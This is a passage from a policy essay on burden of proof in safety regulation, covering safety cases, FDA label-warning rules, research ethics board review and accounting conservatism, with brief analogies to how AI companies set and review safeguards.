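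*Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists faults in the military safety cases of that period, including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only whether the authors had followed the process. Haddon-Cave had recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would start from the dangers, but the ministry rejected the idea.

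### Do safety cases invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the trouble lies in the method as well as in how people used it for the Nimrod. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* and other papers. One of them, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for a conclusion one has already reached. People asked to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is, and they can nearly always find some. Leveson also suggests that regulators who read their argument may adopt the same outlook when they should be challenging it.

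Leveson prefers rules that prescribe how engineers must analyse a system. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, she argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody chooses what information to give the regulator. This seems too strong, since engineers who follow a prescribed process still have to judge which failures are plausible and how much damage is tolerable. If Vaughan is right, NASA's engineers followed their procedures faithfully and still persuaded themselves that the O-ring damage was acceptable.

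Other engineers doubt that the bias is peculiar to safety cases. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias was such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft parts did not suffer from it badly. In a related exchange, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one participant wrote that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reported seeing no systematic difference in how assessors treated them. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements, and any of them would find it hard to notice a bias that everyone shares.

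Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases but consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only when a system is finished. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective, so Leveson's alternative has the same gap in its evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

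The most useful reply is to assign someone to argue the other side. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* holds that a good case must also ask why the system might be unsafe. A regulator could require reviewers to search for those reasons themselves and record where they looked and what they found. A Nimrod reviewer with that duty would have had reason to ask where fuel could leak and what hot surfaces were nearby. The requirement would not guarantee a good search, but a reviewer who had not read the reports would have found it much harder to sign off.

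### Power, independence and time

People in these cases often had the power to stop and did not use it. Hardy had said that he would not go against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol's managers could have stopped the launch during the half hour their customer waited on the line. The NRC's staff had already prepared an order to shut the reactor down. Both groups held back because they believed they needed proof of danger first.

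NASA could easily stop a launch when nobody had to win an argument first. At lunchtime on 27 January it called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds, and nobody had to prove that the wind would destroy the shuttle. Vaughan notes that NASA delayed that mission three times and the one before it seven times. But NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joints. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below a 53°F limit if he had known of one.

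Fixing a limit in advance settles how much evidence is enough before a launch is at stake, but the limit can be crude. Thiokol chose 53°F because no shuttle had flown at a lower temperature, not because anyone knew that 50°F was dangerous, and a permanent limit would surely have caused false alarms. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning tests specified in advance.

Independent review did little good when the reviewer did not look for faults or could not act on them. QinetiQ was separate from BAE Systems but did not check its work. The NRC's Inspector General looked for faults but reported ten months after the plant had closed. METR likewise found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey only after the model had been in public use for months. To be able to prevent a release, a reviewer has to see the evidence before the company commits to a date.

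The four years spent on the Nimrod show that extra time does not help people who are only assembling paperwork. Time matters more when there is real doubt, and the default then determines which side benefits when time is short. Thiokol's engineers had an afternoon to prepare their charts, and Rockwell's had about an hour to study the ice. Engineers who run out of time get another day to gather evidence if the shuttle stays on the ground until somebody shows that it is safe, but the launch goes ahead while they are still looking if somebody has to show that it is dangerous.

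## Drug labels: warnings that are easier to add than to remove

A US drug maker that learns of a new danger can often add a warning to its label before the regulator approves it, but it generally needs approval before weakening one. The company can therefore act on a suspicion and argue about the evidence afterwards, whereas the engineers at Thiokol and the staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought they had to prove a danger before anyone could act on it.

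In 1962, Congress shifted the main burden of proof from the FDA to drug manufacturers. Before then, the FDA had to prove that a drug was harmful to keep it off the market, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Since then, the manufacturer has had to show that the drug is safe and effective for the uses on its label. The FDA approves the label's exact wording along with the drug, so the rule on label changes applies when later evidence makes that wording out of date.

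### How the rule works

The rule is section 314.70 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is online as eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. A company that wants to change a label sends the FDA an application with a description of the change and the data behind it. By default, it must wait for approval before selling the drug with the new label. It can skip the wait if it has newly acquired information and wants to do one of the following:

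- add or strengthen a warning, a precaution, a listed side effect or a statement about who should not take the drug
- add or strengthen a statement about abuse, dependence or overdose
- add or strengthen a dosage instruction to make the drug safer to use
- delete a false or unsupported claim about what the drug does

The company can then use the new label as soon as the FDA receives the application. The FDA still reviews the change and can reject it.

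FDA's *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008) explains that "reasonable" evidence of a causal link is enough to add a warning, even if it does not show that the drug probably causes the harm. This low standard also makes warnings hard to remove, because a company that wants to delete one in effect has to show that no reasonable evidence for it remains.

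The rule makes sense if a missing warning does more harm than an unnecessary one, since patients keep taking the drug while the FDA reviews the evidence. It also accounts for companies' incentives. A new warning usually reduces sales, so a company that asks for one probably believes the danger is real, whereas a company that asks to delete one would profit from the deletion whether or not the drug was safe. The exception is a company that adds doubtful warnings to protect itself from lawsuits.

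The FDA amended the rule in 2008 with that problem in mind. It argued that too many warnings can put people off useful drugs or distract them from more important dangers. The amendment specified that the new information must reveal risks that are different in kind, more severe or more frequent than those the company had already reported to the FDA. A new analysis of old data can qualify, as can information that the company had but never submitted.

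Critics replied that a company could now delay a warning by claiming that its evidence was not good enough. Some wanted a lower standard for when a company may warn than for when it must. The FDA refused because it regarded its labelling standards as both a minimum and a maximum. It also insisted that the amendment only codified its existing practice.

A company also normally needs approval to change the Highlights, the summary at the top of the label, which includes a short version of any boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind). The FDA can waive this requirement. It can also ask a company to use the fast route for any other label change, not only for stronger warnings. The asymmetry therefore restricts companies much more than it restricts the FDA.

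### Why FDA approval did not protect Wyeth

In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court gave companies a strong reason to use the fast route. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine in 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's nausea drug, directly into her vein. Some of it reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Using a drip would have almost eliminated this risk. The label warned about gangrene but did not specifically warn against direct injection.

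Levine sued, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the court reduced to account for an earlier settlement with the clinic. Wyeth argued that it could not have obeyed both Vermont law, which required a stronger warning, and the FDA, which had approved the existing one. The Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, which Wyeth could have analysed as they accumulated. The Court held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times".

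A company can still escape liability if it has "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the warning. Wyeth had none, since it had never sent the FDA an analysis of the dangers of direct injection. Neither Wyeth nor the government could name a case in which the FDA had taken action against a company for strengthening a warning by the fast route. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court explained that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve the warning.

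The dissenting justices thought that the physician assistant's mistakes had caused the injury and that a jury should not overrule the FDA's judgment. Their concern about juries was reasonable, because a jury sees the injured patient and not the patients who benefited from the drug. But the Vermont courts found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given more than passing attention to the choice between injection and drip, so the jury had little FDA judgment to overrule. The FDA had left one of Wyeth's label submissions unanswered for eight years.

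### When a company does not want to warn

The rule lets a company raise its estimate of a risk but does not make it want to. Merck had evidence in March 2000 that its painkiller Vioxx might cause heart attacks. In a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, those taking Vioxx had four or five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected people's hearts. The trial had no placebo group, which could have settled the question. But to explain a fourfold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent three quarters of heart attacks, far more than anyone had shown aspirin could prevent.

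Merck could have added a warning at once and continued to investigate. Instead it negotiated with the FDA, which proposed in October 2001 to put the heart risk in the label's Warnings section. Merck wanted it in the less prominent Precautions section, where it appeared in April 2002, two years after the trial. A later trial with a placebo group found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. The prospect of lawsuits had evidently not been enough to make Merck add a warning promptly.

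The FDA was in a weak position because it could not order a company to change its label. Its main alternative was to move against the drug itself, a drastic response to a dispute about wording. A senior FDA official told the Senate in 2005 that the agency had to negotiate the language with the company.

In 2007, after several drug-safety failures, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes. Public Citizen's *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings* cites Vioxx as a prominent example of those failures. When the FDA learns of a risk that belongs on the label, it notifies the company, which has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If they disagree, the law normally allows 30 days for discussion and then 15 for the FDA to issue an order. The company then has 15 days to comply or a shorter time to appeal. A dispute like the one over Vioxx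 could therefore end in about three months. But the FDA first has to learn of the danger, and the company usually has the data before the FDA does.

Generic drugs fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, and the incentive from *Wyeth v. Levine* does not apply to their makers. A generic drug must normally carry the same label as the brand-name version, so its maker cannot add a warning that the brand lacks. *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) involved two women who developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug for years. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue the makers for failing to warn, because the makers could not lawfully have changed the label on their own. If a pharmacist had given the women the brand-name drug, *Wyeth v. Levine* would have let them sue.

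This leaves a gap when generics take most of a brand-name drug's sales. The brand-name maker then has less reason to study the drug, and the generic makers face little liability for an outdated label. FDA (2013) proposed letting generic makers strengthen warnings before FDA review, as brand-name makers can. Generic companies objected that this would be costly and could put different warnings on identical drugs, and the FDA withdrew the proposal in 2018.

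### Twenty-two years of warnings on hormone therapy

The boxed warning on menopausal hormone therapy shows how long a warning can remain in place despite doubts about its scope. In the 1990s, more than one in four American women took estrogen, alone or with a progestin (a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone). According to *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025), many people assumed the treatment would prevent heart disease and dementia as well as treat menopause symptoms.

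The Women's Health Initiative tested that assumption in randomised trials with more than 26,000 women. In 2002 it reported that women taking estrogen with a progestin had more strokes, blood clots and breast cancers than women taking a placebo. Results from a second trial, of estrogen alone, followed in 2004. The FDA began changing labels in January 2003, and its boxed warnings eventually covered heart disease, blood clots, breast cancer and probable dementia.

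The warnings were based on trials of two kinds of pill but covered a whole class of drugs, including low-dose vaginal creams, which put much less estrogen into the bloodstream. They also did not distinguish women by age, although the women in the trials were 63 on average, about a decade older than most women who start treatment. An analysis published in September 2025 found no increased risk of heart problems for women in their 50s who took the hormones, a higher risk for women in their 70s, and unclear results for women in their 60s.

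In November 2025 the US health department, HHS, announced that the FDA was starting to remove most of these warnings from the box. The box stays on estrogen-only drugs that act on the whole body, because estrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. The FDA's leaders gave their reasons the same day in *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Makary, Nguyen and colleagues). They argue that treatment has a better balance of benefits and risks when it starts before the age of 60 or within ten years of menopause, and that many newer products appear safer than the pills in the trials. The data on side effects will remain further down the label.

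The case for changing the boxed warning was good, especially for vaginal estrogen. Calls to remove the warning from vaginal estrogen were long-standing, and a petition to do so had gathered more than 26,000 signatures, according to Ms. Magazine's *This FDA Decision Could Transform Menopause Care* (2025). JoAnn Manson of Harvard, one of the researchers behind the original trials, supported the removal because the box "scares everyone away" regardless of their age and health.

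But Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, and his colleagues went well beyond the evidence on safety. They cite reductions of 25 to 50 percent in fatal cardiovascular events, 50 to 60 percent in fractures and 35 percent in Alzheimer's disease, based on papers from 1980 to 1996. Research of that period mostly compared women who had chosen hormones with women who had not, and those who chose them tended to be healthier already. The Women's Health Initiative ran its trials because such comparisons were unreliable. Manson told Perrone that the evidence for overall health benefits was less conclusive than Makary suggested.

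The government also understated the breast cancer finding. HHS called the increase in the 2002 trial statistically non-significant, and the first results were borderline. But after about 20 years of follow-up, women who had taken the combined pill had 28 percent more breast cancers than the placebo group, a statistically significant difference. Women who had taken estrogen alone had 22 percent fewer. The extra risk from the combined pill was small in absolute terms, about one more diagnosis for every 1,000 women treated for a year. Makary and colleagues attribute it to a progestin that is no longer commonly used.

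Critics also objected to how the FDA reached its decision. It did not convene one of its standing advisory committees, which Makary called "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". Instead, he invited a dozen doctors and researchers to a panel in July 2025. They overwhelmingly favoured the drugs, and many consulted for drug makers or prescribed hormones in private practice. Makary had promoted hormone therapy in a book. The FDA took public comments afterwards, but Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research said that scientists should have scrutinised the evidence at a formal meeting.

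Removing a warning from the box could also hide it from the patients who most need it. Consultant360 reports that ASCO, a society of cancer doctors, responded to the decision by warning of the risk that estrogen-sensitive cancers will recur. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale made a similar point about women with a history of such cancers.

Labels changed slowly even with the regulator's support. In February 2026, FDA announced that it had approved new labels for six products and that 29 companies had submitted changes at its request. It approved three more in October, again without an advisory committee, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). Demand for estrogen patches rose after February. By September, CBS News' *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action* (2026) reported that women were struggling to find them.

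### What the hormone warning cost

According to FDA figures, about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription for hormone therapy in 2020, roughly 5 percent of the about 41 million women aged 45 to 64. If a quarter had used it, as in the 1990s, there would have been about 10 million users.

The difference of 8 million does not measure the harm. Some of those women would have been taking hormones to prevent heart disease, and the trials gave them good reason to stop. Prescriptions also fell sharply after the results came out in 2002, before the FDA had changed any labels, so news coverage and doctors' reading of the trials must account for part of the decline. Makary and colleagues suggest that exaggerated fear kept about 50 million women from the benefits of treatment, but that figure seems to hold only if nearly every woman who went without hormones would have wanted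 them and done well on them.

The box probably deterred some women for whom treatment was suitable. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, told Perrone that he could spend 30 minutes counselling a patient, who would then read the warning at home and get scared. Hot flushes and lost sleep do substantial harm to millions of women, even if nobody can say how much of that harm the box caused.

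### Did the antidepressant warning do harm?

The boxed warning on antidepressants may have increased the harm it was meant to prevent. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4 percent of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 percent of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA ordered a boxed warning that October. In 2007 it extended the warning to young adults and added a statement that depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

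The drugs also help some young people. Bridge and colleagues (2007) pooled 27 trials and estimated that doctors would have to treat ten depressed young people for one more to improve, and 112 for one more to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. At those rates, a warning that kept 1,000 depressed young people from treatment would prevent about nine cases of suicidal thoughts or attempts, and about 100 people would miss an improvement. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the warning would do more good than harm, because a suicide attempt is far more serious than a missed improvement, and untreated depression can also lead to suicide.

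The best-known study of the warnings' effects, by Lu and colleagues in the *BMJ* (2014), followed about 2.5 million adolescents and young adults in 11 health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31 percent below the earlier trend among adolescents and 24 percent below it among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22 percent above trend among adolescents (two extra per 100,000 people) and 34 percent above it among young adults (four extra per 100,000). Deaths by suicide did not change.

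The weakest part of the study is its use of these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. The researchers chose this proxy because the health plans often failed to record whether an injury was deliberate. Barber and colleagues replied in the *BMJ* that it is a poor measure, since many attempts involve other drugs or methods and some poisonings are accidental. They also pointed to national surveys and hospital data that showed no comparable rise. The evidence that fewer young people took antidepressants is much stronger than the evidence that more of them attempted suicide.

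Studies of whether the warnings led to more suicides have had trouble with timing and trends. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) linked falling prescriptions to a 14 percent rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004, but critics pointed out that American prescriptions mostly fell after that rise. Lu and colleagues (2020) estimated nearly 6,000 additional suicides among young people by 2010. Their estimate assumes that an earlier decline in suicides would have continued without the warnings, so it is too high if the decline was ending anyway.

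Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *Health Affairs*, relying on the studies with the strongest designs. They found consistent evidence that diagnosis and treatment of depression fell, signs that poisonings and suicides rose, and no good evidence of the closer monitoring the FDA had intended. They called on the FDA to reconsider the boxed warning. Several of them had worked on the studies under review, which is a reason for caution but not a flaw in the data. The warning very probably reduced treatment. It may well have increased harm, but it reached the whole country at once, so researchers have no similar group of unexposed young people to compare.

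### What a review date would change

The American rule specifies who may add a warning and how quickly, but it does not require anyone to check later whether the warning is still right. A company can apply to remove a warning at any time, but it may prefer not to, because it can expect a lawsuit if a patient is then injured. A generic manufacturer has to wait for the brand-name drug's label to change.

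If the FDA had scheduled a review for five years after the first hormone warnings, it would have had to reconsider them in 2008. By then, researchers on the Women's Health Initiative had published an analysis suggesting that the effect on the heart depended on how long after menopause a woman started treatment. The evidence might not have justified removing the boxed warning, but the FDA could have added ages to it or written a separate warning for vaginal creams. A review date makes such partial corrections more likely because the regulator has to consider the wording before pressure builds to delete the whole warning.

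What happens to a warning if the FDA doesn't act by the review date matters as much as the date itself. If the warning expired unless the FDA renewed it, a busy agency could drop a sound warning by missing a deadline, and companies would gain from delay. A safer rule would keep the warning in place until the FDA decides, and require the agency to publish its decision and reasons by the review date. Those who want the warning removed would still have to make the case for removal, but they would get an answer.

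A defined route for removal would also specify who can apply, what evidence they need and who judges it. The FDA could promise, for example, to narrow a warning when randomised data show no increased risk in a particular group, and to have the evidence judged by an independent committee whose members' financial interests are public. Under such a rule, vaginal estrogen might have lost its warning years earlier, and Makary could not have used a panel he chose himself instead. The FDA could also require a waiting period between applications, as the EU's AI Act does.

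A review date is most useful if the regulator, when it issues the warning, also plans how to collect the evidence. In 2004, the FDA could have arranged for health plans to record deliberate self-harm properly, and said how large a fall in antidepressant treatment or rise in suicide attempts would lead it to revise the boxed warning. An AI company that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger could likewise name the trial that would justify relaxing them and the date by which it will report the result. It would need a much shorter interval than five years, since it may replace the model within months.

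## Research ethics boards: a burden that was reversed

Since 2019, US research ethics boards have had to justify some of their caution in writing, whereas nobody has to justify keeping an old warning on an American drug label. Congress made these boards a condition of federal health research funding in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service tracked African American men with syphilis for decades without offering them penicillin. An institutional review board, as the law calls it, has at least five members. It must approve most federally funded research on people, and most trials of new drugs and medical devices, before the work starts. About 2,300 boards reviewed such research in 2021, more than half of them at universities, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

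### How a study gets its rating

Each study goes to one of three levels of review:

| Level | Typical study | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | An anonymous survey | No board review, once someone who knows the rules confirms the exemption |
| Expedited | A minimal-risk study using only procedures on an official list, such as taking a small blood sample | One experienced board member |
| Full | Anything riskier, including trials of new drugs | A majority of the board at a meeting, including a non-scientist |

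A study is of minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no greater or more likely than in daily life or a routine medical examination. Researchers benefit from a low risk rating, and federal guidance since 1995 has advised institutions not to let them decide that their own studies are exempt. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets a company exempt its own hiring tool.

Under the traditional procedure, doubt led to more review. The official list of procedures dates from 1998, and the research-services company Sabai (2026) still reproduces its instruction that an activity should not be assumed to be of minimal risk "simply because" it is on the list. The reviewer therefore had to decide that each study was of minimal risk, and could send it to the full board if unsure. A single reviewer could approve a study or ask for changes but could not reject it, so serious objections also went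 to the full board. Approved studies came back for review at least once a year.

Boards also had more to fear from approving too much than from approving too slowly. The failings GAO describes from federal inspections include consent forms that did not explain the risks, approvals based on too little information, and missing minutes. None of them concerns a board that took too long or sent a harmless study to a full meeting. An injured participant can complain about the board, but patients who would have benefited from a delayed study seldom know it existed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser made much the same criticism of the drug regulator.

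### What the delays amounted to

GAO cites a RAND study of 263 boards in 2017 and 2018, which found that full review took about 25 days on average at government boards and 44 days at university boards. Among the few boards that gave GAO their own figures, two at research institutions took about 18 weeks to reach final approval, and two independent boards took about three weeks.

When a study runs at several sites, much of the review work is duplicated. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* examined how 14 American hospitals handled one standard protocol. Thirteen of them conducted their own reviews, and none required any change to the protocol or the consent form. The protocol was for a study of how to improve care, so it may have had no problems to find, but one review could have established that.

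Approval times can also vary enormously for the same protocol. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* covers an observational study of patients with brain injuries. Approval took a median of 114 days. The fastest boards, in Serbia and Romania, took one day, while a British centre waited 535. Since the study was the same everywhere, the differences came from the boards, the researchers' paperwork and national rules. Central review took longer than local review, with a median of 138 days against 50, partly because some countries also required local approval. Centralising review therefore saves time only if it replaces local review.

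### The Michigan checklist

These figures measure delay, but the harm from a delay depends on what was delayed. In 2003 Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University planned a programme to make intensive care safer in Michigan hospitals. It included a checklist of precautions, such as hand washing, for inserting catheters into large veins. These catheters can cause dangerous blood infections.

*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reported results from 103 intensive-care units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The study had no comparison group, so some of the decline might have happened without the intervention.

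According to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*, a reader of the article complained to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees the boards. The Hopkins board had rated the project exempt as research on existing records. In a July letter, OHRP (2007) pointed out that the records had not existed when the researchers applied, and that the researchers were testing changes to patients' care. It concluded that the project had needed a board's approval and, unless a board waived it, the informed consent of both patients and staff.

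By November, Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project. The Michigan hospital association had told its hospitals to immediately suspend "all activities related to the Initiative", according to a second letter from OHRP. Hopkins also promised to stop accepting exemption applications from similar federally funded projects that would collect new data, so one mistaken low rating led to higher ratings for a whole class of studies.

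The surgeon Atul Gawande called the decision "bizarre and dangerous" in the *New York Times*. In a passage quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, he wrote that Hopkins had also had to halt plans to extend the programme to other states. OHRP closed the case in February 2008, finding that the hospitals were now using the checklists purely as part of ordinary care, so the work no longer needed a board's approval (OHRP, 2008). It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

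OHRP was right that the exemption did not apply. But by its own account, the project probably needed only a review by one person, with no consent forms. The project, which had missed this step, stopped for about three months. In its letters to Hopkins and the hospital association, OHRP never considered how a suspension might harm patients.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, the programme prevented about 120 infections a month. The units supplied 1,981 months of data covering 375,757 days of catheter use, or about 190 days per unit per month, which comes to about 19,500 days a month for 103 units. The estimate assumes that infections fell by 6.3 per 1,000 days in every unit. It is probably high, because a few units with very high rates, which may have been small, raised the mean. Even so, a month's delay in bringing the programme to a similar group of hospitals could have allowed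 dozens of infections.

Patients in Michigan may have lost much less. Relias Media's timeline describes a hold on collecting follow-up data, and hospitals could lawfully keep using the checklist. Any hospital could have adopted it without asking a board, as long as nobody was studying the results. The rules covered the risks of research, so hospitals had to justify measuring whether the checklist worked but not using it. An AI rule could make the same mistake if it required approval to run and publish a safety test but not to release an untested model.

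### Turning part of the burden round

The government published a major revision of its research rules, known as the Common Rule, in January 2017. It took effect in July 2018, and institutions had to comply with most of it from January 2019. Its aims included reducing paperwork for low-risk studies and better protecting participants.

The new text in the eCFR lets a board use expedited review for a study on the list "unless the reviewer determines" that it involves more than minimal risk. An advisory committee to HHS explained in 2017 that listed studies are now presumed to involve minimal risk, and that a reviewer who disagrees must document why. A reviewer who accepts the low rating does not have to explain it. Yearly re-review of studies approved this way also stops by default, and section 46.115 of the rule requires a board that wants to continue it to record its reasons.

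This is an asymmetric burden in reverse, because a reviewer must now explain more to raise the rating than to leave it low. The burden is light, since sending a study to the full board requires a written reason but no extra approval or new evidence. Writing the reason should take a careful reviewer a few minutes, and the requirement makes it harder to send a study to the board because of a vague worry. The written reasons also form a record, so an institution could find out whether its reviewers keep giving the same poor reason.

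The presumption is defensible because the listed procedures are familiar and doctors know their risks well. The committee's proposed version included drawing up to 550 millilitres of blood from a healthy adult over eight weeks, collecting hair and nail clippings, and moderate exercise. Reviewers still had to consider who the participants were. A survey would not qualify, for example, if leaked answers could expose people to prosecution and the researchers had not protected against that risk. AI companies could justify a similar presumption for minor updates to a model they had already tested thoroughly, but a much more capable model has no comparable record.

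The burden was only partly reversed. In 2015 the government proposed to stop treating some quality-improvement work as research, which might have spared a project like Pronovost's, but HHS lists this among the proposals left out of the final rule. As of a 2023 GAO report, the FDA's separate regulations for drug and device trials still required yearly re-review, even after expedited approval. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy accordingly limits the new presumption to research under the Common Rule.

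There is little evidence about the effects of the change. RAND collected its approval times before it, so they can serve only as a baseline. GAO found that neither HHS nor the FDA had assessed how well boards protect people, partly because no validated measure exists. Even counting reviews is difficult. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined number of studies for each board, which made its workload look eight times as large. Researchers studying the revision for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found similar errors and told GAO that these made it hard to tell how much reviewing was happening anywhere.

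The government could have introduced the presumption at some institutions a year before others, then compared approval times, injuries and complaints. Without a comparison of this kind, no one could tell from the available data whether the reversal saved months of needless review or let some risky studies through.

### A fake study and a fake board

University boards have little financial reason to hurry, but independent boards, which do not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, sell their services. A sponsor unhappy with one board can take its next study to another. In 2009 GAO tested how easily someone could abuse the system.

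In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress that GAO investigators had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk". The investigators sent a trial plan to three independent boards.

Two of the boards asked for so much detail, including the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan, that the investigators gave up. A member of one board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told this board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and nobody checked this claim against the FDA's public database.

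ProPublica identified the third board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said it had trusted its members' credentials and had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions". The FDA then sent it a warning letter listing five serious violations, and Coast announced it would close, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

The investigators also invented a review board and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS registered the fake board and accepted it to oversee the fake device company's research. Three HHS employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, roughly ten each per working day, and did not check whether the information was true. HHS officials told GAO that more checking would not be worthwhile even if they had more staff.

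One approval out of three does not give a reliable failure rate, especially since GAO chose boards with relatively light paperwork. But a sponsor needs only one approval. If one board in 20 would pass a dangerous study, a sponsor that tried ten boards at random would have about a 40 percent chance of finding one that would (1 − 0.95^10). An AI company that chooses the best of ten safety arguments creates the same problem.

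### The growth of commercial review

Independent boards have since taken over much of the work. By GAO's count, they reviewed 25 percent of research on new drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by disrupting research at universities and hospitals. Two companies owned by private-equity investors, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92 percent of the independent boards' share. Independent boards grew partly because industry was funding more trials and wanted quick reviews. NIH and HHS also began to require a single board for many studies with several sites, and independent boards had more experience in that role.

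Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit and speed might make independent boards less attentive to harm. Senator Warren's office (2023) said GAO had raised concerns about conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight, and that private-equity ownership had made both worse. GAO was more cautious, reporting the experts' worries but not measuring whether independent boards made worse decisions.

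Defenders of independent boards reasonably attribute the boards' speed to the fact that they may meet several times a week and can pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. University boards may also spend time trying to improve a study's design, in addition to checking its safety. Independent boards told GAO that they bar members from owning shares in the company and keep sales staff out of meetings. Some experts also thought investment had improved training.

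Universities have conflicts of interest too, because they receive money for the research their boards approve. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, a quarter of those with industry ties said they had voted on a study in which they had a conflict, and a fifth said they did not always disclose their conflicts. Moving review back to universities would therefore still leave it to institutions with a conflict of interest.

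Inspections offer weak evidence against the independent boards. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 7 percent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent of all inspections. Inspectors mostly check procedures and records, so a board can pass inspection and still make bad decisions. The FDA also devoted 47 percent of its inspections to boards in hospitals and healthcare organisations, which never handled more than 15 percent of the drug research. OHRP did not complete a routine inspection of an independent board until 2022, when it found violations.

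It is still uncertain whether sponsors deliberately look for lenient boards. The company that approached GAO's fake board wanted to add a clinic to a trial already under way, and it may have cared only about speed. But if careless boards tend to be faster, choosing a board for speed could have much the same effect as choosing one for leniency. Coast advertised quick reviews and had approved trials for major drug companies. Because the market is concentrated in two big companies, sponsors have fewer boards to try, but lax habits at either company would affect far more trials.

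Regulators could make it harder to shop for a lenient board by requiring sponsors to tell each board about earlier reviews of the same study. When GAO contacted one of the boards that had resisted its fake device, someone there asked whether another board had approved it. The rule would have to cover withdrawn applications as well as rejections, because a sponsor could otherwise withdraw once a board's questions suggested a refusal. An AI company that chooses its own outside evaluators could shop for lenient ones in the same way, which is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports.

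## Company accounts: losses recorded on weaker evidence than gains

Accountants have for centuries required better evidence to record a gain than to record a loss, a practice they call conservatism. Watts (2003), in *Conservatism in accounting part I*, defines it as the difference in the verification required for profits and losses. The adage "anticipate no profit, but anticipate all losses" is the extreme version. Conservatism restrains managers, who prepare the accounts and whose pay and reputation often benefit from high reported profits. Like an AI company rating its own model, managers know more than anyone else about what they are reporting on, but they also prefer a particular answer.

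Suppose one company sues another for $10 million, and the lawyers on both sides think the claimant has a 70 percent chance of winning. Under international accounting rules, the defendant must record a loss once it is more likely than not to lose and can estimate the amount, so it deducts $10 million from this year's profit. The claimant may record a gain only when it is virtually certain to win, so it describes the claim in a note to its accounts and adds nothing to its profit. Together the two companies report a $10 million loss, although the lawsuit can only move money from one to the other.

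If the claimant wins next year, it records the gain then. If the defendant wins, it cancels the loss it recorded earlier, which adds $10 million to that year's profit even though it earned nothing extra.

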